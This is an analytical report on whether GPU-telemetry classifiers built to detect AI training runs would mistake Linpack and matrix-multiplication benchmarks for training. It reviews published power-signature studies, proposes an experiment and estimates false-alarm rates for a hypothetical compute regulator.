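Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models. The GPUs trained an AI model in 867 runs, ran a finished model in 352 and did something else in 185. The researchers disguised the training in 421 of the training runs, which has no bearing on honest benchmarks.

They divided each run's once-a-second readings into 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. Software then calculated 166 features of each window. Most are simple statistics, such as average power or the spread of the clock speed. Others describe change over time, such as how closely the power draw matches its value ten seconds later.

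A random forest of 400 decision trees uses these features to choose a label. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests (for example, whether average power is above a certain level) and votes for one label. The random forest did slightly better than the other methods Rahman and Tajdari tried. The simplest of those, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy, so combinations of readings seem to carry much of the information.

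On runs held out of its training data, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly, and 97.4% of the windows it flagged came from AI training. Its false-positive rate was 3.06% across windows from all non-training runs, about two-thirds of which were inference. Only 65 of the 537 non-training runs (12%) were scientific programs. If they also supplied 12% of the non-training windows, the forest could have flagged a quarter of the scientific windows and no other non-training windows, and the rate would still be about 3.06%. The errors are probably spread more evenly, but the overall rate doesn't rule this out.

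Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from each run together when they split the data, but runs of the same workload could appear in both the training and test sets. The 98.2% therefore partly measures how well the forest recognizes workloads it has already seen. In a stricter test, they held out one whole workload at a time and got an average accuracy of 97.6%. That is a better guide to HPL-MxP if the training data contain nothing like it. However, the study had only about 90 undisguised workloads, so the forest could have misclassified two of them every time and still averaged 97.6%.

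### Why a Linpack run might pass the first stage

Rahman and Tajdari recommend a two-stage version for real use. The first stage classifies each window as AI or non-AI, and the second classifies those labeled AI as training or inference.

The first stage relies heavily on absolute levels. Rahman and Tajdari name peak memory use, power draw and sustained tensor-unit use, but none of their nine readings measures tensor units directly, so general GPU utilization is presumably the proxy. A large HPL-MxP run has high values for all of these.

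The second stage uses only the shape and timing of the readings, not their absolute levels, so it cannot memorize how much power or memory a particular model used on a particular chip. But its training data contain only AI work, so it would label any Linpack window that reaches it as training or inference.

The two-stage design also makes borderline cases more likely to be classified as AI. Suppose a single three-label classifier gave a window of HPL-MxP a 35% chance of being training, 25% inference and 40% something else. It would label the window "something else" and raise no alarm. With the same probabilities, the first stage of a two-stage classifier would put the chance of AI at 60% and pass the window on. The second stage would then label it training, which is more likely than inference, and the monitor would raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari chose two stages partly to keep real AI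 work from being missed in this way. That is sensible for a detector of training, but it increases the risk of a false alarm for a benchmark that resembles AI.

It is hard to predict which label the second stage would assign to Linpack. Several of its features measure signs of inference, such as idle time between requests. A Linpack run has little idle time, which might make a training label more likely. Other features measure repeating patterns in the power draw, which a well-tuned Linpack run may not show when sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari don't report separate error rates for the two stages, so their results don't show how often harmless work passes the first stage.

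### What the test data leave out

Rahman and Tajdari give fast Fourier transforms and n-body simulation as examples of their scientific runs. Neither is a good substitute for Linpack, because a Fourier transform does little arithmetic for each number it moves, and an n-body simulation, which calculates the forces between many particles, usually needs little memory. They don't mention testing Linpack, any other LU benchmark or plain matrix multiplication.

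Linpack may still be included, since the paper gives only examples and refers readers to a public code repository for the source of every workload. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding page for follow-up work, identifies the repository as Rahman's GPU-monitoring project. Anyone citing the 3.06% rate as evidence about Linpack should first check that repository for an LU or GEMM program.

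The runs were also limited to one server and at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive on larger clusters because the chips have to communicate so much. But large Linpack runs also exchange gigabytes at every step, so heavy communication alone would not distinguish training from Linpack.

When Rahman and Tajdari trained the forest on eight of the nine GPU models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. Forests trained on a single consumer GPU did much worse and often scored below 50% on data-center chips. All nine models came from NVIDIA, so a monitor on Frontier or Aurora, which use AMD and Intel GPUs respectively, would need new training data or at least a new test.

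Rahman and Tajdari cite two earlier studies as evidence that a monitor can distinguish undisguised AI from other computing, but neither study tested this.

In the first, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released data on 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster with NVIDIA V100 GPUs and challenged others to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job was training. Each example covered 60 seconds, with nine readings a second from seven sensors. Their best classifier, another random forest, was 93.02% accurate on samples from the middle of a job but only 81.8% accurate on samples from the start, perhaps because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every type of network.

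Random guessing among 26 equally common types would be right about 4% of the time, so telemetry contains a lot of information about a job. But every labelled job was AI training, so a classifier trained only on these data would have to label a Linpack run as one of the 26 networks. Tang and colleagues planned to add other scientific work later.

Rahman and Tajdari's link for the second study leads to *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, by Weakley, Michael and colleagues, although they list it under a different title. The paper describes how Indiana University tracked 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs. A panel of experts separated AI from other work without a classifier, by reading the names of 645 applications and the descriptions of users' projects. They judged 53% of the applications to be part of AI work. This method would probably identify an honestly labelled Linpack run at once,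 but it requires records that an outside verifier may not have or trust.

Weakley and colleagues also found that, in jobs that used GPUs, the GPUs were active only 26% of the time on average. A Linpack run that keeps its GPUs busy almost constantly would therefore be unusual on such a cluster. If a detector's non-AI examples came mostly from lightly used GPUs like these, it could learn to treat heavy use as a sign of AI.

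### Studies that included Linpack or matrix multiplication

Combs, Nazor and colleagues report the clearest test with Linpack in *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads*. They measured the power of four small desktop machines once a second while the machines ran 13 workloads, including Linpack and two forms of matrix multiplication. They then used a random forest to classify each of 225 traces from two of the machines, training it on the other 224, and it identified the correct workload more than 85% of the time.

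That figure is an average over workloads as different as Linpack and an idle computer. When Combs and colleagues grouped 30 traces from the other two machines by similarity, the compute-heavy programs fell into one group and were hard to tell apart. They also cite research from 2008 in which a broad class of CPU-intensive programs was indistinguishable from Linpack by eye. These results suggest that it is easier to tell from a slow power meter that a machine is working hard than to tell what it is working on. None of the programs trained a neural network, so the study couldn't measure how often Linpack would be mistaken for training.

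Granados, Probst and colleagues extended this work to 388 traces from 21 programs in *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*. They joined five traces end to end, and their software had to find the boundaries and name each part. It attributed 78% of the readings to the right program, and the underlying classifier correctly identified 85% of whole traces. The programs included matrix multiplication and stochastic gradient descent, a method that also underlies neural network training. The version tested came from a data-analysis library and ran on a desktop computer. The averages don't show how often the software confused matrix multiplication with stochastic gradient descent.

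In a more modern comparison, Jain and colleagues used processor and memory counters to group workloads, and a 32-bit matrix multiplication fell in a different group from Llama 2 training. They used only three groups and did not try to identify training. The matrix benchmark multiplied a single pair of 25,536 × 25,536 matrices. They didn't give it a power class, so the study doesn't show whether its power draw resembled that of training.

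Jain and colleagues' power results for other programs, though, suggest that AI workloads can be hard to distinguish from scientific simulations. They measured the power of AMD GPUs every one or two milliseconds and grouped programs by how often their power reached various levels. One group contained image generation and language-model inference alongside simulations of molecules and materials. When they added a new language model, Qwen1.5-MoE, its power profile most closely matched that of MILC, a particle physics simulation. This method ignores the order of the readings, so a classifier that also used timing might do better.

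Gargiulo and Kulp's study of supply current, described earlier, is closer to a test of Linpack because it labelled bare matrix multiplication as non-AI work. But it measured only one GPU, so it could not include the communication or the changing pace of a large factorization.

### When "LU" does not mean Linpack

Two other power studies list a benchmark called LU, which is easy to mistake for the factorization in Linpack. It belongs to the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a set of programs based on fluid dynamics, and uses the Gauss–Seidel method, which improves an approximate solution by repeatedly sweeping through the equations. Unlike Linpack, it doesn't factorize one huge dense matrix or spend its time on GEMM.

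In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to detect unauthorized work, such as cryptocurrency mining, by comparing power readings with a reference set from known programs. They measured the power supply to a rack of 36 CPU servers 120 times a second and ran 12 scientific benchmarks 50 times each. Their classifier reached a precision of up to 97% (the share of its identifications that were right) and a recall of 95% (the share of a program's runs that it found). Under this approach, a legitimate Linpack run could raise an alarm simply because Linpack was not in the reference set.

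Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, tested a similar method on one IBM server with 200 readings a second. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98% when the benchmarks always ran with the same settings. It fell to about 85% in a second test, which used different versions of the programs and a varying number of parallel processes. Further tests suggested that the varying number of processes caused some of the errors. Operators also change Linpack's matrix size, block size and process grid from run to run, so a classifier with examples of only one configuration might fail on another.

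| Study | Linpack | Plain GEMM | AI training | What the classifier had to identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Training or not |
| Tang and colleagues | No | No | Every job | Type of neural network |
| Jain and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Similar use of processor and memory, or similar power |
| Combs and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Program |
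| Granados and colleagues | No | Yes | Simple models only | Program and its start and end |
| Copos and Peisert | No | No | No | Program |
| Köhler and colleagues | No | No | No | Program |

### What a 3% error rate would mean for one large run

Suppose that the 3.06% rate applied to Aurora's HPL-MxP run and that similar readings were available from its Intel GPUs. The run lasted about 11,000 seconds. With a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, each GPU would yield

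(11,000 − 30) ÷ 15 + 1 ≈ 732 windows

and 3.06% of these is about 22 false positives. Across 57,000 GPUs, there would be about 41.7 million windows and 1.28 million false positives, all from one harmless job.

If the errors were independent, the monitor could handle them easily by checking whether most of a job's windows looked like training. With 22 of 732 windows flagged, most would not, and the chance of a wrong majority would be negligible.

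But the errors would almost certainly not be independent, because neighbouring windows overlap, all the GPUs run the same program roughly in sync, and each step of the factorization closely resembles the one before. *hpl phases*, a collection of power measurements from ordinary HPL, describes the power draw of a seven-minute run on 34 GPU servers as smooth, with a strong drop near the end, but a 630-server CPU system in the same collection had large, very short variations in power.

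Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% as the window grew from 15 seconds to two minutes. If random noise caused most of the errors, eight times as much data should have removed many of them. It seems more likely that certain workloads, or certain parts of them, consistently look like a different kind of workload.

A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra windows. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two windows, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always occur together. Then n windows contain as much information as

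n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is the same within and between GPUs, Aurora's run gives:

| Correlation between errors | Independent windows from one GPU | Independent windows from all 57,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 732 | 41.7 million |
| 0.01 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Even with a correlation of 0.1 between windows, the whole machine would provide only about as much information as ten independent windows. With perfect correlation, the classifier would flag either all 41.7 million windows or none of them.

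### Verdicts for whole jobs

A monitor should therefore produce one classification per job instead of treating every window as a separate alarm. A cloud provider can learn from its scheduler which GPUs belong to a job, but an outside verifier might have to group them by network traffic, as Jiang and colleagues' system does. A misclassified Aurora run would then count as one error, which someone could investigate.

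If the classifier makes the same mistake in every window, a majority vote of the windows will repeat it. The main advantage of a job-level verdict is that it can use evidence no single window contains, such as the job's total length, shrinking network messages, hours without a checkpoint and the drop in GPU power at the end. The monitor could give a provisional answer after a few minutes and revise it as this evidence accumulates.

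*Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes an open-set classifier for job power profiles, which can report that a job matches none of its known types. For an unfamiliar benchmark, that would be better than a forced choice between training and inference, though someone would still have to decide what to do with the unknown jobs. *TRACE artifact*, the published code of a study on auditing AI clusters, similarly treats detecting a large training run and ruling one out as separate tasks. A monitor may have too little evidence to do either, especially when a benchmark lasts only a few minutes.

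### The missing experiment

A direct test would run HPL, HPL-MxP and GEMM stress tests on the same servers as real training jobs and compare how the classifier labels each one. A GEMM stress test multiplies matrices repeatedly to check chips for faults or overheating. In some ways it is harder to distinguish from training than Linpack is, since its matrices can stay the same size and it can run for as long as the operator likes. But each GPU can run it alone, so a lack of network traffic might distinguish it from training.

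The most important choice is what to leave out of the classifier's training data. If the researchers simply mixed all the runs together, the classifier could learn to recognize the particular benchmarks in the test, and the result would reveal little about a detector without such examples. They could instead train it several times:

| Dense linear algebra in the training data | Tested on | Question it would answer |
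|---|---|---|
| None | GEMM, HPL and HPL-MxP | How does a detector treat benchmarks it has no examples of? |
| GEMM only | HPL and HPL-MxP | Are simple tests on single GPUs enough to prevent false alarms? |
| GEMM and HPL | HPL-MxP | Can the 64-bit benchmark stand in for the mixed-precision one? |
| All three, from other machines | All three on a new machine | Do the examples carry over to new hardware? |

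To be realistic, the training jobs should include large, efficient language-model runs that keep the tensor units busy. A small or badly tuned job would be too easy to distinguish from Linpack. The researchers should also add inference and ordinary simulations. They should cut all the recordings to similar lengths, because otherwise the classifier might separate the workloads by duration alone, and the result would not apply to the first minutes of a job. A second analysis could use whole jobs to measure how much duration helps.

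Köhler and colleagues' results show why the settings should vary. Each benchmark should run with several matrix sizes, block sizes and process grids, and on one, a few and many servers. HPL-MxP should run in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The researchers should record number-format counters, faster power readings, network traffic and storage writes as well as the nine standard readings, to find out which extra signal removes the most errors. For a two-stage detector, they should report how many benchmark jobs pass the first stage and how many of those the second stage labels as training.

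The number of runs determines how low an error rate the experiment can establish. If the true false-positive rate per job is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% after about 59 runs if p is 5%, and after about 299 runs if p is 1%. So about 300 HPL-MxP runs without a false alarm would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Repeating one configuration 300 times would be much weaker evidence, for the same reason that 732 windows from one GPU are weaker evidence.

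This would not be very expensive on a modest cluster. If each run took five minutes on 64 GPUs, 300 runs would take 25 hours and 1,600 GPU-hours, not counting setup or the training jobs. Full-system runs cost far more, but researchers wouldn't need to schedule their own, because an operator preparing a TOP500 entry could record the telemetry during runs it had already planned.

The follow-up project on Manifund could cover a small part of this. Its main aim is to stop operators from forging software readings, and its budget includes six consumer GPUs and sensors for heat, sound and magnetic fields. Adding a GEMM stress test and a small HPL-MxP run would show whether those sensors can distinguish matrix multiplication from training. Testing the effects of communication among many servers would still require a larger cluster.

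## How often do these runs take place on large clusters?

Benchmark runs for published rankings are rare. Only 27 machines joined the TOP500 in November 2026, and even operators who compete hard for a high rank probably use their machine for such runs less than 2% of the year. Unpublished tests are probably much more common, because operators can use the same programs to test a new machine before accepting it, check it after repairs or find faulty servers.

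| Kind of run | When it happens | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Record attempt, and the tuning runs before it | Mostly in the months before the June and November lists | All or nearly all of a machine |
| Acceptance test | Between installation and handover to the buyer | One server up to the whole machine |
| Check after maintenance | After repairs, upgrades or a shutdown | Part or all of the machine |
| Burn-in or health test | Before a server enters service, or when it seems faulty | One server, sometimes thousands at once |

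### Counting record attempts

TOP500 (2026) called the 27 new systems on November's list the lowest number ever by a wide margin. They make up 5.4% of the list, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The other 473 systems were already on it, and a machine can stay on the list for years without running the benchmark again. Frontier and Aurora, for example, still have the HPL scores they had in November 2024.

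Turnover was higher a year earlier. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) counted 45 new machines in the November 2025 edition and still called it the weakest list since June 2024. Eleven of the 45 had only CPUs, and the other 34 had the kind of hardware that would be monitored for AI training.

TOP500 reports that the last-place machine on the June 2026 list had been 475th six months earlier, so at least 25 new or faster machines must have overtaken it. The number of new systems was probably well above 27, since otherwise November's total would not have been a record low by a wide margin.

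Counts of new systems miss repeat runs. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) says El Capitan's operators measured it again for that edition and JUPITER Booster's operators submitted a new result, although both systems were already on the list. Such reruns seem uncommon at the top. In TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), LineShine and HPC7, owned by the Italian energy company Eni, were the only newcomers to the top ten, and the other eight systems kept their old scores.

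| Edition | New systems | Changes among the largest machines |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 45 | El Capitan and JUPITER Booster measured again |
| June 2026 | Probably well above 27 | LineShine and HPC7 new; eight scores carried over |
| November 2026 | 27 | None in the top ten |

Most new entries are also too small to resemble the training of a leading model. Microsoft's Eagle has 2,073,600 listed cores, which correspond to 14,400 H100 GPUs and their CPUs. It scored 561 petaflop/s, or about 39 teraflop/s per GPU. At that rate, the slowest machine on the November list, which scored 2.857 petaflop/s, would need only about 73 H100s.

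A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach about 39 petaflop/s. The 100th machine on the June list reached 21.85 petaflop/s, so fewer than a fifth of the 500 were that fast. If new machines are spread evenly down the ranking, at most about five of November's 27 would be that large. The biggest new machine was South Korea's Hangang, which entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

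### Turnover on the HPL-MxP list

TOP500's announcements list the leading HPL-MxP results but not the number of new entries. The top of that ranking changes slowly too. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier held the first three places in both November 2025 and June 2026, and Aurora's and Frontier's scores date from November 2024 or earlier.

TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* reports that SoftBank's CHIE-4, new to the TOP500 in November 2025, took fifth place in that edition's mixed-precision ranking. LineShine entered the mixed-precision ranking in fourth place in June 2026. Both machines first appeared with HPL and HPL-MxP results at the same time, which suggests that operators tend to run the two benchmarks in one campaign. A monitor that receives notice of an HPL attempt should therefore expect HPL-MxP runs around the same date.

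There are slightly more entries than machines because ABCI 3.0 held two places at once in 2025, one for its 16-bit result and one for its 8-bit result.

### Three campaigns on Aurora

Aurora is an example of how runs bunch together early in a machine's life. Goto and colleagues describe three campaigns within about a year, each timed for one of the twice-yearly supercomputing conferences where TOP500 announces its list. They give the size and speed of each result, but the durations below are estimates. The estimates for the November 2023 run and the first HPL-MxP run are based on the assumption that the matrix took up as much memory per node as in the later runs.

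| Campaign | HPL result | HPL-MxP result | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 0.585 exaflop/s on 5,439 nodes | None | 3.4 hours |
| May 2024 | 1.012 exaflop/s on 9,234 nodes | 10.6 exaflop/s on 9,234 nodes | 4.4 + 3.2 hours |
| November 2024 | Carried over from May | 11.64 exaflop/s on 9,500 nodes | 3.1 hours |

The four successful runs took about 14 hours in total, or 0.16% of a year. Tuning runs would add to this. Goto and colleagues adjusted many settings together during limited periods of access to most of the machine, and they don't say how many attempts they made. If each published result took ten full-length runs, the total would be 141 hours, or 1.6% of a year. The real figure could be lower, since engineers can do much of the tuning on fewer nodes or with smaller matrices.

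As of September 2026, Goto and colleagues report no full-system submissions from Aurora after November 2024, because the machine had entered normal operation and large allocations of its time went to science. Their statement covers only submissions, so it doesn't rule out private runs. They also call the benchmark settings the current reference configuration for Aurora, so its staff could easily run the same test again after a repair.

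The timing of these runs may be more useful to a monitor than their annual total. A full-system job on a new machine in October is much more likely to be Linpack than a similar job two years later, when researchers use the machine every day.

### Acceptance tests and checks after maintenance

A buyer normally tests a new supercomputer before accepting it from the vendor. Linpack is useful for this because it loads the processors, memory and network together and then checks the answer. It can reveal weak servers or links that slow the run, and faulty chips that make the answer wrong.

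Many of these runs do not appear on the TOP500. The Next Platform reports that plenty of machines run HPL during their shakedown, the trial period before normal service, without submitting the result. It names the Chinese national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among the sites that stay off the list.

One fault can lead to several runs, as the sudden power drops on ARCHER2 did. Frontier ran HPL four times on one day in January 2024, when it had already been on the list for more than a year. A monitor on either machine would have recorded a group of similar jobs within days or hours.

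The number of such tests depends on the operator's routine. Suppose an operator shuts a machine down for maintenance four times a year and runs HPL twice after each shutdown. On a machine like Aurora, eight runs of 4.4 hours would take about 35 hours, or 0.4% of the year.

The operator could save most of that time by using a smaller matrix. Halving the number of unknowns cuts the work to an eighth, so a 4.4-hour run would take about 33 minutes at the same speed. It would also need a quarter of the memory. A detector trained on record attempts, which fill the memory and last for hours, might therefore fail to recognize a routine check on the same machine as Linpack.

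### Tests of single servers

Burn-in means running new hardware hard for a long time so that weak parts fail before users depend on them. A health test is usually shorter and can take place whenever a server seems faulty. Both can use Linpack or a GEMM stress test.

Linpack on one server is over quickly. Goto and colleagues ran HPL on a single Aurora node with n = 307,968 and measured 139 teraflop/s, so the run took

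(2/3) × 307,968³ ÷ (139 × 10¹² per second) ≈ 140 seconds

Dell Technologies reports HPL speeds of 368 teraflop/s on one server and 1,489 on four. If each server has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the matrix fills 90% of that memory, HPL would take about 35 seconds on one server. At Dell's reported HPL-MxP speed of 1,435 teraflop/s for one server, an HPL-MxP run would take about 25 seconds with a 32-bit matrix or 72 seconds with a 16-bit one.

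A detector that labels 30-second windows would get only a few windows from such a run, and sometimes none. But a 24-hour burn-in would need almost 2,500 of the 35-second runs in a row. The GPUs would pause briefly between runs, so the power draw might dip about every 35 seconds. That is much slower than the training rhythm Kimpson and colleagues look for, though it could resemble a training job with very long steps. A GEMM stress test could instead keep the power draw steady throughout the burn-in.

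Single-server tests can far outnumber full-system runs. A cluster with 1,000 servers that tests each one monthly runs 12,000 tests a year, or 365,000 if it tests them daily.

If an operator starts a separate copy of the test on each of 1,000 servers at once, the building's power meter records a single rise. With eight GPUs per server at 700 watts each, that rise would be about 5.6 megawatts, as much as one large training job might cause. But a network monitor would detect almost no traffic between the servers, which would be strong evidence against training on that scale.

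### Clusters that stay off the list

The list covers only a small part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the AI chips in use have the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The 500 machines on the list have a combined HPL speed of 19.57 exaflop/s. At Eagle's speed per GPU, about 500,000 H100s, or about 3% of Epoch's figure, could match that total. The comparison is rough because HPL measures 64-bit speed and many AI chips are weak at 64-bit arithmetic, but the gap is much too large for that to explain.

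The same article reports that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, but Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a cloud company. TOP500's organizers say growth has shifted towards "AI factories", very large data centers built for AI. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) likewise links the record low in new systems to AI data centers' demand for hardware.

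China's largest scientific machines are mostly missing as well. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, names two that have no official result, with peak speeds of 1.5 and 2.05 exaflop/s, and suspects there are several more. China had only 18 systems on the November 2026 list, against 163 for the United States.

The number of TOP500 entries understates how much testing is done on the clusters where a training detector matters most, but those clusters may not run Linpack often. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, describes HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. An AI company has little to gain from a TOP500 rank, and a short training job would be a better test of how its cluster will perform. It still has to find faulty chips, though, and GEMM tests are a simple way to do that.

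Some commercial operators run HPL on ordinary cloud hardware. Morgan complains that many entries on the list come from cloud and telecommunications companies, mainly in China, whose machines do no real scientific work. A Linpack run may be the only time those clusters operate like supercomputers, and a monitor would have no history of scientific jobs to compare it with.

### How many alarms would be false?

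The effect of these runs on a monitor depends on how many there are compared with training jobs. Let B be the number of benchmark jobs in a year, T the number of training jobs, p the share of benchmark jobs that the detector flags, and r the share of training jobs that it catches. Then

share of alarms that are false = B·p ÷ (B·p + T·r)

This leaves out inference and scientific simulation, which would add false alarms of their own.

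Take an imaginary regulator that monitors 100 clusters, each with 8,000 accelerators in 1,000 servers, and examines only jobs on at least 1,000 accelerators. All the numbers in the next table are assumptions:

| Jobs above the size cut | Assumption | Jobs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Record attempts and tuning | 10 clusters, 20 runs each | 200 |
| Acceptance tests | 20 new clusters, 10 runs each | 200 |
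| Checks after maintenance | 100 clusters, 4 runs each | 400 |
| Training | 100 clusters, 50 jobs each | 5,000 |

Suppose the detector catches 99% of training jobs, so it raises 4,950 correct alarms. If it flags 3% of the 800 benchmark jobs, close to the overall rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for windows, it adds 24 false alarms:

24 ÷ (24 + 4,950) ≈ 0.5%

But the false-positive rate for Linpack could be much higher than the average. If the detector flagged every benchmark job, it would raise 800 false alarms, and false alarms' share of all alarms would rise to 14%. Most alarms would still be correct because training is so common on these clusters.

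The same detector would produce a larger share of false flags at a scientific computing center. With 500 training jobs instead of 5,000 and the same 800 benchmark jobs, 5% of its flags would be false at the lower error rate, and 62% if it flagged every benchmark.

### When most training is declared

A verifier may already know about most training because the operators have declared it. It would then investigate only the alarms that match no declaration. Suppose that just 5 of the 5,000 training jobs are undeclared, and that operators haven't declared their benchmarks:

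| Share of benchmarks flagged | False alarms a year | Undeclared training jobs caught | Share of remaining alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 | About 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 400 | About 5 | 98.8% |
| 100% | 800 | About 5 | 99.4% |

The detector is no worse than before, but a larger share of its alarms would be false because the total no longer includes the training jobs that triggered most of them. If it flagged only 0.6% of benchmarks, half of the remaining alarms would be false.

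Even if a high share of alarms are false, there may be few enough to investigate easily. At the 3% rate, the verifier would have to investigate about two benchmark runs a month across all 100 clusters, which a small team could do by asking for job records. At 100%, there would be about 15 a week, probably arriving in bursts as operators prepare for the same lists or bring new clusters into service.

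### Adding the single-server tests

If the operators also test every server once a month, the 100,000 servers produce 1.2 million tests a year. The size cut excludes all of them if the monitor can tell that each test is a separate job.

If it can't, and all the servers in a cluster run their tests at once, the monitor may count each monthly round as one job on 8,000 accelerators. That adds 1,200 apparent jobs, bringing the total to 2,000 benchmark jobs.

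A regulator that wants to find small training jobs has to drop the size cut altogether. Assume that this adds 200,000 small training jobs, or 2,000 per cluster, along with the 1.2 million tests. The table gives the share of alarms that would be false in each case, with no declarations to set any jobs aside:

| Share of benchmarks flagged | Large runs only | Large runs, plus each monthly round counted as one job | No size cut |
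|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 15% |
| 50% | 7% | 17% | 75% |
| 100% | 14% | 29% | 86% |

Without the size cut, even the 3% rate would produce about 36,000 false alarms a year, or 99 a day. Most would come from tests that use one server for about a minute. Excluding jobs shorter than ten minutes would remove the single Linpack runs and very little training, but the long burn-in tests would remain.

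The results also depend on whether the regulator counts jobs or time. Suppose the 800 large benchmark runs average an hour each and the 5,000 large training jobs average a day. If the detector flagged every window of both kinds of job, benchmarks would account for less than 1% of the flagged windows but 14% of the flagged jobs.
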